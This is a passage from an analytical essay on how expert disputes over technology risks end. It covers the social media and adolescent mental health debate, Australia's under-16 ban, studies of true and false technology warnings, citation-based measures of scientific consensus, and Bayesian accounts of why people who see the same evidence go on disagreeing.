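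The high percentages do not mean that the experts agree with Haidt or with one another. Someone who thinks a minimum age would save lives and someone who thinks it would be useless can both accept that the evidence is insufficient. In the first survey, two-thirds of the experts believed the claim about social deprivation and 17 percent thought it was probably false. Nearly everyone approved the final summary because the organisers had hedged it until both believers and doubters could accept it. The later rounds did not ask again who believed the original claim.

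Each side then found support in the results. In *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, a post on Haidt's newsletter After Babel, Haidt and Rausch stressed the first survey. More experts thought each of the 26 claims true than false, and for 21 claims the ratio was at least five to one. That ratio excludes everyone who answered "don't know", the largest group on three claims. A reader's comment on After Babel quoted Capraro as saying that the statement found causal evidence only for sleep problems, and pointed out that many experts had reported field studies that the organisers could not find. Capraro and colleagues warn that some of the answers about belief were opinions rather than conclusions from evidence.

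The choice of experts drew objections too. Capraro and colleagues invited Odgers, Orben, Przybylski and Ferguson, but none of the four is an author, and people with more critical views seem to have been more likely to drop out. All the claims came from one side's book, and none were about benefits. According to The Ringer's *What experts really think about smartphones and mental health* (2025), the survey angered many researchers. Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science* objected that it repeated the faults of earlier consensus statements on television and video games. A retitled version of the paper, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, drops "consensus" from its name, and its abstract reports that most of the other claims lack sufficient evidence.

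Asked about the overall effect of social media on adolescents, two-thirds of 150 experts answered that it depends on the context, while 26 percent called it negative and 4 percent positive. The majority answer looks like a middle view, but the experts who gave it could still disagree about the size of the effect. A researcher who thinks that Instagram badly harms a vulnerable minority of girls could choose it, and so could one who thinks that tiny harms and tiny benefits cancel out.

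Official reviews have not settled the matter either. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1 percent of their sources and reached different conclusions. Their chapter appeared in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, as did Haidt and Rausch's.

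### Laws that did not wait

Governments began to legislate while researchers were still arguing about the quality of the evidence. In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), Mansfield, Ghai, Przybylski and colleagues found consistent shortcomings in the research on digital harms to young people and urged scientists to correct them before studies of AI multiply. Haidt and Rausch think the laws are justified anyway. They would hold social media to the standard of a civil trial, where the more probable side wins, because making children wait until 16 does little harm and leaving them exposed to a dangerous product could do a great deal. Some of Capraro's experts doubted that waiting does so little harm, since gay and transgender teenagers and those with disabilities rely on these platforms for support. Others replied that the same teenagers also face more harassment there.

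Australia acted first, and since December 2025 platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts or risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The regulator has begun a two-year study of more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). In the first results, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent between December and March, but the share using any platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported significant falls in accounts on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. Most children who had accounts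 before the law kept them or opened new ones, and the regulator blamed weak age checks. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

A smaller study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85 percent of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms after three months, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and relatives. Daily use stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. These figures don't yet show whether the law affects mental health. If this many children keep using the platforms as before, a finding of no improvement would be weak evidence against Haidt's theory.

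Other governments have not waited for the results. The United Arab Emirates set a limit at 15 in June (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*), and that month ABC News reported a British plan to ban under-16s (*The UK is banning children's social media use*, 2026). French lawmakers agreed on a compromise text for under-15s in July. By then at least 20 countries had adopted or proposed age-based restrictions, and five had nationwide measures in force (Hürriyet Daily News, *Countries move to tighten social media rules for children*). The rules vary widely. Brazil makes platforms link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents (Hürriyet Daily News, *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*). Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments mostly prefer requiring platforms to be safer by design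 over complete bans. That is a middle position on policy, and it is largely consistent with Odgers' calls for reform.

American school districts and state governments have sued the platforms, and WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), a commentary on the volume, notes that a jury recently found Meta and Google liable for harming young users' mental health. That verdict does not settle whether social media has harmed the mental health of a generation.

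Many schools have also banned phones. Haidt and Rausch say these bans are beginning to produce educational benefits. But the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2026 that locking phones in pouches had close to zero effect on test scores, attendance and bullying in American schools. In the expert survey, 93.6 percent accepted that the evidence was too limited and inconsistent to judge how phone-free schools affect mental health.

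### The argument from earlier panics

Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) gives a historical reason for doubt. It describes how, in 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Similar fears followed about television and then video games. In Orben's account, adults worry when a new technology spreads among the young. Politicians pass the question to scientists, who start from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last case. Years later, before they can give a firm answer, a newer technology arrives and attention shifts to it.

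Orben's cycle differs from Grady and Castro's tech panic cycle, in which the public finds out that its fears were groundless. On her account, people abandon the questions before answering them, so the present calm about radio is poor evidence that radio was harmless.

Haidt and Rausch reply that parents today are reacting to changes they see in their own children, while adults in the 1950s were reacting to distant news stories about comic books. But parents in 1941 could also watch their children sitting by the radio, so Haidt and Rausch make a stronger case when they cite trials, the companies' own research, and measured declines in mental health across many countries. Several false alarms in a row are a reason to demand good evidence for the next one, but they don't show that it is false.

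### What has narrowed and what has not

Opinion has moved most clearly on whether young people's mental health has declined at all. When Haidt and Rausch began collecting studies in 2019, they often heard that the trends reflected changes in diagnosis or were confined to the United States. By 2025 almost every expert in Capraro's panel accepted that there was evidence of a decline in several Western countries, and Odgers had accepted it the year before. Opinion on this question therefore converged on the alarmed side's position rather than on a middle view. A few panel members still objected that teenagers' self-reports are unreliable and that recent American data showed improvement.

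Published averages from trials of social media's effect on an individual were never very far apart, ranging from about 0.09 to 0.28 standard deviations. The argument is now mostly about how to describe effects of that size. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving well-being, accepts that many scholars would consider 0.09 trivial, but argues that the same effect on millions or billions of young people could still add up to substantial harm. Other influences may be larger. According to a summary of the *World Happiness Report 2026* posted by CommBox, the gain in life satisfaction associated with moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school was four times as large, for girls in Britain and Ireland, as the gain associated with moving from high to low social media use.

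The camps remain far apart on whether social media caused the trends in young people's mental health. Haidt (2023) announced a "surprising convergence" among the leading opponents and named Hancock as an example, but a year later he listed Hancock among the sceptics again in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic*. Odgers was still arguing against bans in a TED talk in April 2026, according to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*. Haidt and Rausch now put more weight on whether the product is safe than on what caused the trends, but their view of social media's role has barely softened, from "a substantial cause" in 2023 to "a substantial contributor" in 2026. They expect the academic debate to go on for many years.

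The agreement in the expert statement is therefore mainly about wording. Some researchers in neither camp may have changed their views, but nobody has asked the same people the same questions about causation at two different times, so there is no way to tell.

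## How often do warnings about technology prove true?

Some of the best-known technology disputes of the past fifty years have been over recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, GM crops and social media. None has clearly ended with most specialists holding a middle estimate on the main question of danger. But four cases are weak evidence about disputes in general. Even if a third of all disputes ended in the middle, there would be about a one in five chance that none of four picked at random had done so.

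These four cases are not a random sample either, because people remember disputes that were loud and long. Suppose that a decisive test settles 70 of every 100 disputes within a couple of years, while the other 30 drag on. If writers remember one in ten of the quick disputes and half of the slow ones, they will have 7 quick cases and 15 slow ones to draw on. They will then believe that about two-thirds of disputes drag on, when only 30 percent do.

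People who collect cases to make a point add a further bias. Grady and Castro gathered alarms that faded, while the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* contained only warnings that officials had wrongly ignored. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume (2013), that the editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none they considered suitable. Checking every case on a longer list is a better test, provided nobody chose the cases by their outcomes.

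### Mazur's 31 American warnings

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, examined 31 public controversies in the United States between 1948 and 1971, taken from a list that Edward Lawless published in 1977. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book of the same name, he wanted old cases because later knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them.

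Lawless compiled the list before the outcomes of many of the disputes were clear, so he is unlikely to have favoured one outcome. But the list includes only warnings that became controversies. The publisher's page for Mazur's book quotes a reviewer who noted that no comparable study existed of ignored warnings that later proved true. The sample is also small, so even if it were random, a result of 58 percent would be compatible with a true share of about 40 to 75 percent.

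Mazur made the judgments himself, with about thirty years of hindsight. He acknowledged that opponents of a technology predictably rate its risks higher than its supporters do, and that some critics would call any verdict political.

He then looked for early signs that a warning would prove true, and the best was its source. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also less likely to prove true if they appeared when the news was already full of other health scares.

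Warnings that journalists or their sources had made unusual efforts to promote were as likely to be valid as those that received routine treatment, perhaps because a frightening story attracts attention whether or not it is true. If heavy promotion is equally common among true and false warnings, its likelihood ratio (its probability if a warning is true divided by its probability if the warning is false) is 1. A reader who starts with Mazur's odds of 18 to 13 should therefore keep those odds after seeing the warning on every front page.

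The warning about the insecticide DDT did not fit either of Mazur's rules. Rachel Carson, who made the warning famous in *Silent Spring* (1962), was trained as a scientist but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, one about weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur considered false, and one about the drug thalidomide, which was true.

Mazur's signs need to be tested on new cases. A summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes what appears to be the same project. The researcher would first judge the warnings and then search them for distinguishing signs. Searching 31 cases for patterns will probably turn up some that arose by chance.

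### Hansen and Tickner's 88 alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner instead started with warnings that somebody had already called false. They wanted to check whether the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist, as critics often complain. They first published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

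The team searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases. Most of the cases came from a few books critical of environmental alarms. The researchers then compared each case with reviews by international bodies or, where none existed, with national reviews and journal articles.

They called a case a regulatory false positive if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they put at 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

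| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

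The four false positives were saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu and southern corn leaf blight. Only the first two were technologies. The blight was a crop disease, and the swine flu warning was about an epidemic that never came. In 1976, after twelve soldiers fell ill at one army base, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people got the vaccine.

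Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm explains much of their low count. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and ten of the researchers behind the small study that started the scare withdrew their support for its findings. Most people would call that a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner did not count it because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. Still, not all eleven alarms that led to no regulation should be added to the four, because one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women.

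Many cases were also only temporarily undecided. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided because few studies had followed people who had used them for more than ten years. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the team's criteria for identifying real risks could label a danger real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The team had, for example, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. It had also counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Cox wrote that even a nonexistent risk could meet such criteria, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

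The chapter's own rule for a real risk supports Cox. It requires a hazard and some exposure, but no minimum amount of harm. Benzene in Perrier water counts as a real risk, even though the amounts were tiny, because benzene can cause leukaemia and people drank it. A false positive requires high confidence that there was no such risk, which is much harder to establish.

Even if Cox is right, some of the real risks would become undecided cases, not false positives. If half of them did, there would be 14 real risks, 4 false positives and 46 undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are few.

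They have shown that published lists of false alarms are unreliable. Their conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers does not follow from this sample. Estimating how often regulators act against a danger that does not exist would require a sample of regulations that includes those no book has criticized.

### Why there is no single rate

Mazur's 18 valid warnings and Hansen and Tickner's 28 real risks can't be meaningfully combined into one rate (46 of 119 cases, or 39 percent), because the studies measured different things. Mazur estimated how many controversial warnings were true, while Hansen and Tickner examined how many accusations of false alarm were fair. Hansen and Tickner's results would look the same whether the 88 accusations came from 100 warnings or 10,000.

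The two studies also disagree about the cases they share. Hansen and Tickner credit seven of their alleged false alarms to Mazur, but none met their definition of a false positive. They classed two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. They consider the cranberry scare of 1959, which Mazur judged false, still undecided. Some of these differences come from the requirement that regulators had acted. Others come from how much proof each study required, and from Mazur's judging warnings only true or false, with no undecided category.

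Hansen and Tickner's list includes 28 real risks, four regulatory false positives and 32 undecided cases. Real risks outnumber false positives by seven to one if the undecided cases are left out, but false alarms outnumber real risks by 36 to 28 if every undecided case is counted as harmless. So the evidence does not support a general rule that most warnings are false or that false alarms are rare. Mazur's figure comes closest to a base rate (how often something happened in comparable past cases). It is a nearly even split between true and false warnings, but it covers only American health scares from one period.

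### Disputes that ended at one pole

In several well-known disputes, including the one over leaded petrol, the people who raised the alarm were right. From 1923 American companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Doctors warned that the exhaust would poison the public, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and the industry funded much of the research that followed. Scientists later found that lead lowers children's intelligence even at exposures too small to cause obvious illness, so some of the early critics may have underestimated the danger. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

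The delay was longer for asbestos. In 1898 the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported on the harm its dust did to British workers, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. The danger to miners and factory workers is beyond dispute. Hansen and Tickner also class asbestos in schools as a real risk, but the size of that risk is debatable because undisturbed boards release few fibres.

The dispute over chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, ended much faster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers objected that this was only a theory. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the gases. Aircraft measurements soon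 linked the loss to chlorine. The warning is one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases because a 1994 book still dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm.

The fear that saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes cancer in people appears to have been mistaken. By 1977, studies had shown that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and American law soon required a warning on products that contained it. Researchers later found that it causes tumours in rats in a way that does not seem to apply to people, and Congress removed the requirement in 2000. Hansen and Tickner defend the original decision because nobody at the time could have known that rats were unusual. They also note that the scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners.

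Another fear that came to nothing was that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how press reports in 1999 raised this possibility about a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to investigate. They concentrated on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Such a disaster was very unlikely on theoretical grounds, and cosmic rays had bombarded the Moon throughout its history without destroying it. From the Moon's survival, the committee calculated upper limits on the probability of disaster, ranging from one in 100,000 to two in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions.

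Another group of physicists used the frequency of exploding stars to derive an upper limit on the risk of two in 100 million, which they called safe. The physicist Adrian Kent argued that, with six billion people alive, this limit allowed for an expected 120 deaths, and nobody would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He suggested a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. Kent objected to how much risk physicists with an interest in the experiment were willing to accept for everyone else, though he was not predicting a disaster.

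The collider started in 2000 and ran for more than two decades without harm, so the people who doubted it was dangerous were right. Its safe operation did not answer Kent's question of how small a chance of extinction is small enough to accept.

### Watching agreement form in citations

Mazur and Hansen's team had to decide who was right. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman tried to measure agreement without making that decision. They mapped the citations among scientific papers on a question. They assumed that scientists mostly cite work they agree with, so papers in a divided field should form separate clusters, with most citations staying inside a cluster. As agreement grows, the clusters should become less distinct.

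The measure they used, modularity, is the share of citations that stay within clusters minus the share expected by chance. If a field has two clusters of equal size, about half of all citations would stay inside them by chance. If 90 percent stay inside, modularity is 0.90 minus 0.50, or 0.40, and the field looks split. If 55 percent stay inside, modularity is 0.05, and the field looks barely split. Software can calculate modularity for thousands of papers without anyone reading them.

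Shwed and Bearman tested the method on six claims that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and on two that the public still contested. In *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012), they distinguish three patterns. In a spiral, answers quickly lead to new questions, as in climate research. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, scientists had largely agreed by the early 1990s that people were warming the climate, and then moved on to questions such as how clouds behave. In a cyclical pattern, researchers keep returning to the old question, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, the literature stays much the same because scientists are answering irrelevant criticism from outside, as with vaccines and autism.

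Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark challenged the method in *Detecting communities through network data* (2012). Scientists also cite papers to attack them, and the three showed that a small proportion of hostile citations is enough to change the clusters substantially. They also argued that the clusters may be specialisms rather than opposing camps, and that a scientist who doesn't cite a paper may simply work on something else.

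Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of clusters in the procedure. They also argued that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert readers, whose biases the method was meant to avoid. That was a reasonable practical objection in 2012, but it is weaker now. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation* (2026), used machine learning to separate positive from negative interactions in a Dutch debate on X. Scientific citations are often subtler than social media posts, but sorting them no longer has to depend on a panel of experts.

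The smoking case lends some support to the critics' point about specialisms. The Conversation attributes the long dispute to research that tobacco companies funded to prolong it. A project summary on Grantome traces the unexpected divisions of the 1970s to scientists who were developing a safer cigarette. They had little reason to do so unless they thought ordinary cigarettes were harmful. Some of what looked like dissent may therefore have been a separate line of research.

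The method can still be useful where nobody has surveyed the specialists. adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, applied it to research on the children of same-sex couples, a subject on which a US Supreme Court justice had said sociologists disagreed. They found that researchers had reached a consensus early in this century that these children fare no differently from others. But they had to read the research to learn what the consensus was, because modularity falls in the same way whether scientists agree that a product is deadly, harmless or slightly harmful.

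### How many ended in the middle?

Neither Mazur nor Hansen and Tickner had a category for warnings that proved partly right, so Mazur's list could not include middle outcomes. The warning about DDT, for example, could receive only one verdict, even though Carson's claims about harm to birds have held up well and the evidence that DDT causes cancer in people is much less certain.

Some of the cases Hansen and Tickner describe had middle outcomes. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal review in 1996 found no known damage to most forests, but real damage to sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. Hansen and Tickner classified acid rain as a real risk, although the finding on forests fell between no damage and widespread damage.

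The American rules on nitrites were a compromise. These preservatives prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, but can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. In 1978 officials required bacon makers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction, but did not ban nitrites. Two decades later, cured meat contained about a fifth as much nitrite as before.

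Excluding the 32 undecided cases and the 4 false positives leaves 52 of the 88. At least two of these, acid rain and nitrites, had some kind of middle outcome, and the categories alone cannot rule one out for the other 50. An exact count would require the estimates that both sides gave at the height of each dispute and the estimate that specialists reached later. Neither study recorded these estimates.

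## Why do people who see the same evidence stay apart?

The two camps in the social media dispute accept many of the same survey results but disagree about what they mean. The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two people can see the same evidence, reason without a mistake and still stay apart, or even move further apart. The dispute therefore doesn't prove that either camp is reasoning badly. Values, money and party loyalty also divide people, but a good deal of disagreement could exist without them.

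### What a safe year is worth

Bayes' rule determines how much someone should change an estimate after seeing new evidence. It is simplest in odds, where 50% is 1 to 1 and 1% is 1 to 99. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

Suppose a worrier starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance. Both think a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year and a safe one has none. A year without a disaster is then 90% as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, so it multiplies both people's odds that the technology is dangerous by 0.9. Ten such years multiply them by about 0.35.

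| Safe years | Worrier | Sceptic | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% | 49 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.35% | 25.5 |
| 22 | 9% | 0.1% | 8.9 |
| 44 | 0.96% | 0.01% | 0.95 |

After 44 safe years, the worrier is slightly below the point where the sceptic began. The worrier holds a middle view, the 26% in the second row, only temporarily. A single disaster would move both people to 100%, because a safe technology never causes one. Whichever way the evidence goes, both end up at an extreme, because the true answer is either yes or no.

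In the 1970s, specialists argued about the risks of the K-12 bacterium. Evidence then showed that K-12 could hardly survive in the human gut, and nearly everyone who examined it took it as a reason to think the bacterium was less dangerous. Even Roy Curtiss, who had wanted tighter restrictions, came to agree that K-12 was safe.

In another sense the worrier and the sceptic never get closer, because the worrier's odds are 99 times the sceptic's in every row. The testing requirement in the earlier example was worthwhile for anyone who put the chance of disaster above 0.5%. The two of them would accept it at the start, but after ten safe years the sceptic, at 0.35%, would want to drop it, and the worrier, at 26%, would insist on keeping it. Evidence that brings two estimates closer can therefore also break up a compromise on policy.

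Questions of degree work differently. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, simulates two people who estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. The sceptic starts by expecting heads 11% of the time and the optimist 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses their estimates are about 63.5% and 64.7%, though they still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability that the true rate is above roughly 64%. The same arithmetic would apply to the share of users whom a product harms. Both people end up between their starting estimates only because the true rate is there. If the coin landed heads 95% of the time, both would end up above the optimist's first guess.

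### Danger beyond a level nobody has reached

Now suppose the technology becomes dangerous only beyond some level of power or scale that nobody has reached. Below that level, a safe year is equally likely whether or not the technology would be dangerous above it. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a thousand safe years would leave the worrier at 50% and the sceptic at 1%.

People are often unsure whether they have already passed such a level. If both people think a dangerous technology has a 50% chance of having passed it, safe years rule out only half of the dangerous possibilities. However many safe years go by, the worrier's estimate then falls from 50% to no lower than about 33%, and the sceptic's from 1% to no lower than about 0.5%.

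The dispute over self-copying nanomachines is such a case, since nobody ever built one. A sceptic can still object that this reasoning lets a worrier avoid ever admitting error. The objection is fair if the worrier names a higher level each time the last one passes without harm. But someone who had spread their estimate of the danger over several possible levels in advance would have to lower it a little each time a level passed without harm.

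### Reading one event in opposite ways

The worrier and the sceptic have so far agreed on what a safe year means. Suppose instead that the technology has a near miss, an accident that a safety system contains before it hurts anybody. The worrier thinks near misses are twice as likely if the technology is dangerous than if it is safe, while the sceptic thinks they are half as likely, since a contained accident suggests that the safeguards work. Each near miss therefore doubles the worrier's odds that the technology is dangerous and halves the sceptic's. After three near misses, the worrier's estimate has risen from 50% to 89% and the sceptic's has fallen from 1% to 0.13%.

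Nielsen and Stewart prove that a piece of evidence raises the higher of two people's estimates and lowers the other exactly when its likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person with the higher estimate and below 1 for the person with the lower one. Neither person needs to hold extreme beliefs. In one of their examples, two polling experts learn who has won each party's primary election. One expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers that party's chance of winning the general election from 42% to 33%. The other thinks it has chosen its stronger candidate and raises the party's chance from 58% to 67%.

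In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both groups became surer of their original opinions. Two psychologists later wrote that no sensible way of using evidence could produce this result. Nielsen and Stewart disagree, because they proved that people who trust different kinds of study could reach it by following Bayes' rule. Moving apart is therefore not enough to show that the participants reasoned badly, though they may have.

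### Three theorems about agreement

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people who start with different opinions can expect their predictions to merge if they update by Bayes' rule, see the same unending stream of evidence, and agree at the start on which events are impossible. Under these conditions, each person can be certain that their forecasts of all future events will become arbitrarily close.

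Nielsen and Stewart point out that people who put a claim at 99% and 1% can satisfy the condition about impossible events, while people who put it at one in a million and exactly zero cannot. A sceptic who starts at exactly zero will stay there through any number of disasters. Two people will come to agree about the danger itself only if the evidence also eventually settles that question. Safe years never settle whether a technology is dangerous above a level it has not yet reached. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so two people could satisfy every condition and still disagree for the rest of their lives.

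*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people who start with the same opinions but have seen different evidence must have equal current estimates if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

Suppose a chemist and a doctor both start with a 50% estimate that a technology is dangerous, and each privately runs a test that either multiplies the odds of danger by four or divides them by four. The chemist then announces 80% and the doctor 20%. Each can infer the other's test result, and since the two results cancel, both return to 50%. If both had announced 80%, both would move to 94%, so the estimate they agree on need not lie between the ones they announced. In public disputes, people rarely start with the same estimate or trust their opponents to report honestly, so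 this reasoning seldom applies.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines an assumption behind many results of this kind, that people know what each piece of evidence indicates. In practice they have doubts. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country will probably suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they will start to suspect their instruments. A finding can therefore stop supporting a conclusion when it turns up too often.

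Acemoglu and colleagues show that even tiny doubts of this sort can cause large, permanent disagreements. For any standard model of learning, they can construct an arbitrarily small doubt under which both people are nearly certain that they will end up with significantly different beliefs, even though each is also nearly certain of learning the truth. As Blackwell and Dubins's work would suggest, the two agree on how often each kind of evidence turns up, but they disagree about what explains it.

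Small doubts do not always prevent agreement. In their main example, people fail to agree if they treat big surprises about the evidence as rare but not negligible, but agree if they treat such surprises as vanishingly unlikely. When the doubts are small, two people's beliefs can also be very close for a long time before separating, so a gap that narrows for a while may still not close.

The social media dispute fits this account better than the others. Neither camp would learn anything new from another survey linking heavy use to depression, because both already accept the link and disagree about its cause. Group trials like those Felton proposes would help more, because the rival explanations predict different results.

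### Cultural outlook and the nanotechnology experiment

People's values may also affect what they take the facts to be. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues use the term cultural cognition for people's tendency to form beliefs about a danger that fit their ideas of a good society. They place people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who want to leave people and markets alone, to communitarians, who put more weight on the group. The other runs from hierarchs, who are comfortable with rank and authority, to egalitarians, who are not. Hierarchical individualists tend to dismiss the dangers of technology because admitting them would justify restricting business. Egalitarian communitarians tend to believe in the dangers because they already see business as a source of inequality and selfishness.

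In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested what would happen to public opinion of nanotechnology as people learned about it. Polls had found that the few people who knew about the technology mostly liked it, which suggested that others would come to like it too. Kahan and colleagues call this the "familiarity hypothesis" in the published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

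The team surveyed 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. About 1,500 of them read only a short neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its possible benefits, such as new treatments and cheaper energy, and one on its possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles. Everyone then chose one of four answers, from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

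| Group | Average without the paragraphs | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

After reading the paragraphs, two groups that had held similar opinions moved apart, but the overall average did not change. A poll that reported only the average would have missed the split.

The experiment also counts against the familiarity hypothesis. Among people who read only the description, 81 percent of those who already knew something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But those who knew about it were also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and genetically modified food, which knowing about nanotechnology can't explain. Individualists were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, so people's outlook probably explains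 both their knowledge of it and their optimism about it.

The effect was small, with an average shift of 0.16, as if about one person in six had moved by a single step. Both groups stayed above 2.5, the point at which risks and benefits balance, so on average even the egalitarian communitarians still leaned slightly towards the benefits. The team used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily. They also compared different people instead of questioning the same people twice. They had a good reason, since people who answer twice may change their answers to seem open-minded, but it meant the study could not observe any individual changing sides.

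*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) summarises the team's later experiments on what might widen or narrow such gaps. In one, people read arguments from invented experts and tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever that expert said about nanotechnology. When experts with each set of values appeared on both sides, participants' opinions drew closer together. Another experiment emphasised a particular use of the technology. When that use was consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, while egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it was pollution monitoring, the pattern reversed.

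Kahan and Rejeski thought nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. John Gastil, another member of the team, made a similar forecast in an announcement by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, on the condition that the technology gained a higher profile. Nanotechnology never did, and no large public dispute followed. Kahan and Rejeski had said that controversy was not inevitable, so its absence doesn't refute them. But it suggests that cultural outlook predicts which side people will take better than it predicts whether a dispute will occur.

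Critics of the theory, including the psychologist Sander van der Linden, also object to setting culture against knowledge as though only one of them could matter. Kahan and Carpenter replied, in *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’*, that laboratory studies had discredited the idea that political conflict comes from the public's ignorance of science. That is a reasonable defence of studying culture, but it doesn't show that information usually drives people apart. The political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for such an effect in three large survey experiments and found none. At least one attempt to replicate a related finding, that people who are good with numbers use their skill to defend their own side, has also failed. The nanotechnology result may hold mostly for subjects on which people have a gut reaction and almost no knowledge.

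### Arguing about science instead of politics

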